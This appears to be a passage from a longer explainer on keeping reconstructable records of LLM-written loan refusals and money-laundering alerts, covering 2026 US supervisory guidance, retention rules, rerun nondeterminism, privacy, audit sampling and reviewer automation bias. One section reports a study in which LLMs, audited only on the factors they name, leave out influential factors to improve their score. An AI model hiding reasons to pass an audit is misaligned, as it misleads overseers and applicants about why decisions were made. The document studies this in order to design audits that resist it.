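An examiner who reviews a loan refusal two years later has only the records the lender kept, however carefully the lender chose its reasons. In 2026, US bank supervisors published two nonbinding documents that are relevant to these records.

### What US supervisors ask

In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced its 2011 guidance on model risk jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Bankers knew the old guidance by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, and the new number is SR 26-2, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions themselves) because both are "novel and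 rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that only applies fixed rules. If a lender scores applicants with a random forest, has an LLM write the letters and checks them with a verifier, the guidance would therefore cover only the random forest.

Even for that model, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The same bulletin withdrew a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering compliance and a 1997 one on credit scoring. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

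The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). After an executive order that autumn, federal agencies use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence, so the term covers an ordinary LLM that drafts letters. The framework's central principle is that controls could be stricter where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology (OCC, 2026). A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

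Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes an illustrative method that sorts uses into four tiers. Real-time credit decisions are an example of Tier 1, the most critical, and AI-assisted underwriting falls in Tier 2. One scoring factor is explainability, meaning whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that is good enough for legal obligations such as adverse action notices. "Trace" could mean only that the citations lead to real records, or also that the cited facts affected the score, which Regulation B requires for credit refusals.

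The framework creates no new enforceable duty. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, and National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* adds that it requires no scoring formula and sets no fixed controls for each tier. Existing law still applies, so an examiner who finds that a bank can't explain its refusals wouldn't need the framework, because the bank may have broken Regulation B.

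### Binding duties to keep records

The enforceable record-keeping duties come from older US rules and, in the EU, from the AI Act:

| Rule | What the bank must keep | For how long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The application, the information used to evaluate it, and the notice with its reasons | 25 months after the notice, for consumer credit | In force |
| US rules on suspicious activity | Each report filed and its supporting documents | Five years after filing | In force |
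| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of a high-risk system's operation | At least six months | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |

The two US rules were written for human decisions and ordinary software. If an LLM recommends a refusal, its evidence bundle is clearly information used to evaluate the application. If the LLM only writes the letter after another program has decided, a lender could argue that the LLM's prompt and rejected drafts fall outside the rule. The five-year rule applies only when a bank has filed a report, so it doesn't specify what the bank must keep about an alert it dismissed.

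Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically, so that their operators can notice risks and monitor how they work. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. For credit scoring, the Act doesn't specify that the logs must include prompts, retrieved evidence or drafts. The six-month minimum is also short, since someone may challenge a decision two years later. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, but doesn't mention sorting a bank's money-laundering alerts. The café's bank might therefore have no logging duty under the Act.

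### What a reconstructable file contains

None of these rules gives a bank a usable list for LLM output. To reconstruct the café's alert, an examiner would need roughly the following:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider and settings | Which system wrote this? |
| Full prompt, including standing instructions and the output format | What did the bank ask for? |
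| The evidence bundle as it stood, with the search query and filters | What could the model see, and what did the search exclude? |
| Every draft, including rejected ones | What changed during repair? |
| The verifier's version and messages | Which checks ran, and what failed? |
| Counterfactual runs, each with the response expected beforehand | Did the cited facts matter? |
| The analyst's edits, decision and time of approval | Who took responsibility, and for which text? |

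Only the rejected drafts would show, for example, that the LLM had responded to an error message by attaching another identifier to an unchanged sentence. These drafts are also the easiest records to throw away, since the bank never used them.

Some commercial software already records some of this. UiPath, which sells automation software, documents an audit log for its data-extraction tool that includes the model version, prompt, temperature, seed and name of the processed file. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and the seed fixes the sequence of random numbers. The file name is a weaker record than the file itself, because someone may have later replaced the file with another of the same name. A digest like VERITYGATE's would reveal the replacement.

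The prompt's version number also helps a bank trace an error across files. Suppose a bank discovers that one version of its prompt led the LLM to misread labels in credit histories. Legal 500 reports that, after such a failure, the OCC suggests identifying everyone affected and assessing the harm to each. If every file records the prompt version, the bank can do that in an afternoon instead of having to reread the letters.

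Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard format for the record of each check, containing the claim, the source, a digest of the source, who or what checked the claim, the time and the outcome. An auditor with the source could then repeat the check without the bank's software. The result should be the same for a quoted passage or a recorded amount, but may differ for an inference that another LLM judged. Kadaboina also argues that regulators already require records that let an auditor repeat the checks, but this overstates US law. Two of the documents he relies on, the CFPB's circular 2023-03 and SR 11-7, are no longer in force, and neither prescribed such a format.

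### Why a second run may differ

When an outside company hosts the model, running a case again can give a different result even if the prompt, temperature and seed are identical. An examiner therefore can't rely on a rerun to replace most of the archive. Kadaboina names three causes of the differences: rounding in calculations that the provider runs in batches, variation in which parts of a large model process a token, and updates that the provider doesn't announce.

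A calculator that keeps only three digits shows the rounding problem. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Graphics processors round in a similar way, at much higher precision, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how many other customers' requests they are handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they matter when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, because they can change which token is chosen and therefore the text used to predict every later token.

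Kadaboina doesn't test this claim, but an experiment in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, supports the point about batches. They sent one prompt about Richard Feynman to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 responses gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were the same.

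A bank that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can reproduce its outputs exactly, though the model will run more slowly. A bank that rents a model usually can't, and the provider may have retired the version by the time the examiner arrives, so the bank should run its counterfactual checks while the model is still available and keep the results. If the model is still available, an examiner can run the original file 20 times. Getting "escalate" every time would suggest that the recommendation was stable, while getting it only 12 times would suggest that the café's outcome depended partly on chance, which would not appear in any stored rationale.

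### What the archive costs in privacy

A complete file is also a detailed collection of personal data. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC's data considerations cover what the system creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs, as well as what the bank feeds into it. The privacy considerations include collecting no more data than necessary, limiting access to it, and deleting it on time.

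These aims conflict with the list of records above. The café's alert took eight LLM calls, so a system that saves every prompt in full would hold eight copies of the owner's transactions. Some copies would contain false facts, because a counterfactual run might state that the café had declared $45,000 of cash a month. If that version got into the customer database, the next alert would start from an invented figure. Storing the bundle once, and each counterfactual as a labelled edit to it, avoids most of the duplication and makes the false facts easy to recognise.

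Access needs the same care. Retrieval may have kept a restricted document out of the LLM's prompt, but an auditor's copy of the search results could reveal that the document exists. For money-laundering files, even the existence of the archive entry can disclose that the bank filed a report. Testing for discrimination is harder still, because the bank must keep the owner's birthplace to learn whether it affected the recommendation. There is no neat solution, but a bank could run such tests on a limited sample, under tighter access, and delete the personal data once it has recorded the results and the retention period has ended.

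### Which files and claims to test

Software can check identifiers and most figures in every file. Reading the sources and rerunning cases take more work, so a bank has to choose which files and claims to test in these ways.

The OCC's emphasis on consequences is a reasonable guide to what to test most. Refusals and escalations deserve more tests than internal summaries, and so do decisions close to a cut-off, where a small error can change the outcome. Claims about motive deserve more tests than claims about amounts because a verifier can't check motive. A new model or prompt version also justifies extra tests. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports the OCC's view that conventional validation may not be enough for systems that change often or whose outputs vary.

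Part of the sample should still be random, and the random part should include dismissed alerts and approved loans. Only this part directly estimates the overall error rate. If 60 randomly chosen rationales contain no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free rationales.

Results from the two parts of the sample need to be weighted by each group's share of all refusals. Suppose a lender has 1,000 refusals, of which 100 were close to the cut-off, and tests 50 from each group. Ten explanations fail in the close group and one in the other. The raw failure rate is 11%, but the estimated rate for all 1,000 is 3.8%, or 38 failures (100 × 20% + 900 × 2%). A vendor who tests only easy files can understate the failure rate.

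### How checking only the stated reasons rewards omission

One way to check a file is to test the factors listed as important in the explanation, as the money-laundering system does. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues show that this method can reward leaving a reason out.

They define a factor's influence as the chance that replacing it changes the model's output:

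Δⱼ = P(output with factor *j* replaced ≠ original output)

If replacing an applicant's postcode with others would change the decision half the time, the postcode's influence is 0.5. The model reports a number *p*ⱼ between 0 and 1 for each factor. The tester makes *n* replacements of a factor and records *D̂*ⱼ, the share that changed the output. The score over the tested factors is

*S* = −Σ (*p*ⱼ − *D̂*ⱼ)²

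so 0 is perfect and anything lower is worse. A few replacements give only a rough estimate, which means that even a correct report loses something. The average loss on a tested factor is

(*p*ⱼ − Δⱼ)² + Δⱼ(1 − Δⱼ)/*n*.

The second term comes from the rough estimate and is the same whatever the model reports. If the tester chooses the factors without looking at the report, the model can improve its expected score only by making the first term zero, which it does by reporting the true influence.

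If the report affects which factors the tester checks, leaving out a factor can score better than reporting it truthfully. In an example loan file, the debt ratio has an influence of 1 and the postcode 0.5. The tester checks one factor per file with three replacements, and picks each factor in proportion to its reported importance. After a truthful report, the tester picks the postcode with probability 0.5/1.5, or one in three. Three replacements can never give a share of exactly 0.5, so checking the postcode produces an average loss of 0.5 × 0.5/3 = 1/12. Checking the debt ratio adds no loss, because every replacement changes the decision. The expected score is therefore −1/3 × 1/12, or −0.028. A report that leaves out the postcode scores 0, because the tester never checks the postcode.

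The remedy is to reserve some of the checks and spread them evenly over all factors, whatever the report contains. These are the expected scores in the example:

| Report | No checks reserved | 10% reserved | 25% reserved | All reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors, correctly | −0.028 | −0.029 | −0.031 | −0.042 |
| Debt ratio only | 0 | −0.017 | −0.042 | −0.167 |
| Neither factor | 0 | −0.067 | −0.167 | −0.667 |

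With 10% reserved, telling the truth already does better than naming nothing. But leaving out only the postcode does better than telling the truth until the reserve exceeds about 18%. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers only the comparison with naming nothing. In their simulations on 4,000 benchmark cases, a 10% reserve was enough for about 98% truthful reporting, compared with 63% when the checks followed the report. Their cases may have included few factors like this postcode, which matters in some replacements and not in others. Since a lender can't know that in advance, a larger reserve is safer, and it can give extra weight to factors such as postcode or birthplace. Even at 25%, slightly understating the postcode's influence would bring a tiny gain, and that incentive disappears only if the factors to check are chosen completely independently of the report.

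Giving the agent a bonus for every factor it names in its report doesn't work either. In the simulations, this led the agent to claim an influence of about 0.39 for factors that had none.

The simulated agent calculated its best report exactly, but real models pursue the best payoff less consistently. Zhang and colleagues had five commercial LLMs from the Qwen and DeepSeek families choose from a list of possible reports. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each report, the models mostly suppressed their factors under report-driven checks and reported truthfully under independent ones. When the prompt only described the rules, they chose the truthful report much less often. Repeated rounds with feedback moved their behaviour in the predicted direction, but more weakly.

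There is little reason to think that a bank's LLM now hides factors to escape an audit. The incentive to hide them would matter more if a developer trained a model on the audit score, because the model could learn to leave out factors when doing so raises the score, even if nobody intended it. The people who design the explanations also have this incentive, since a vendor whose contract depends on passing tests of the stated reasons will soon notice that a shorter list is easier to defend.

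### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Most of these systems leave the final decision to a person. According to the National Law Review, the OCC warns that clicking a button to approve an output may not be meaningful oversight, and that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject it. Citations are supposed to supply the information, but they can do so only if reviewers open them.

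Members of the public rarely open the sources cited in AI summaries. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). An analyst who has to sign a file has far more reason to look, so the figure is a poor guide to what bank staff do. It does show that including a link is no evidence that anyone has read the source.

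Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, but checking was voluntary, so they may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

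In a more encouraging experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with an LLM's help. Adding an explanation made them rely more on the LLM whether it was right or wrong, while providing sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers. This study measured reliance and the other measured trust, so the results are compatible if sources help mainly when readers can use them to find mistakes. This favours showing a bank's analyst the relevant policy sentence next to the claim rather than only an identifier.

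Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In a small 2025 trial in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors six patient cases with advice from an LLM. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, although all of them had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI.

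The best test of whether explanations help professionals catch a bad model is slightly older and doesn't involve an LLM. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Unaided, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the improvement could have been chance. The images often showed that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as bone density. This is the kind of explanation that is meant to score well on faithfulness tests, but most clinicians could not use it.

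Asking an LLM for the opposing case as well may help a little. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si and colleagues (2024) had 80 crowdworkers judge factual claims. People worked faster with an LLM's explanation than with search results and were about as accurate, but they followed the explanation too often when it was wrong. They did so less when the LLM explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, but they were still not significantly more accurate than with search results. The field for contradicting evidence in the money-laundering record is a similar idea, though it can only work if the LLM fills it with something an analyst would want to know.

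None of these studies observed bank analysts working through evidence bundles, so a bank has to measure its own reviewers. Their rate of agreement with the LLM is a poor measure. If the LLM is right in 95% of files, an analyst who approves every recommendation without reading the file will also be right 95% of the time. A bank learns more by recording which sources analysts open before they approve a file, and by planting known errors in some practice files that look like the rest of the queue. An analyst who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a true detection rate somewhere between about 36% and 81%, so the bank would need to pool results from several analysts before relying on the results.
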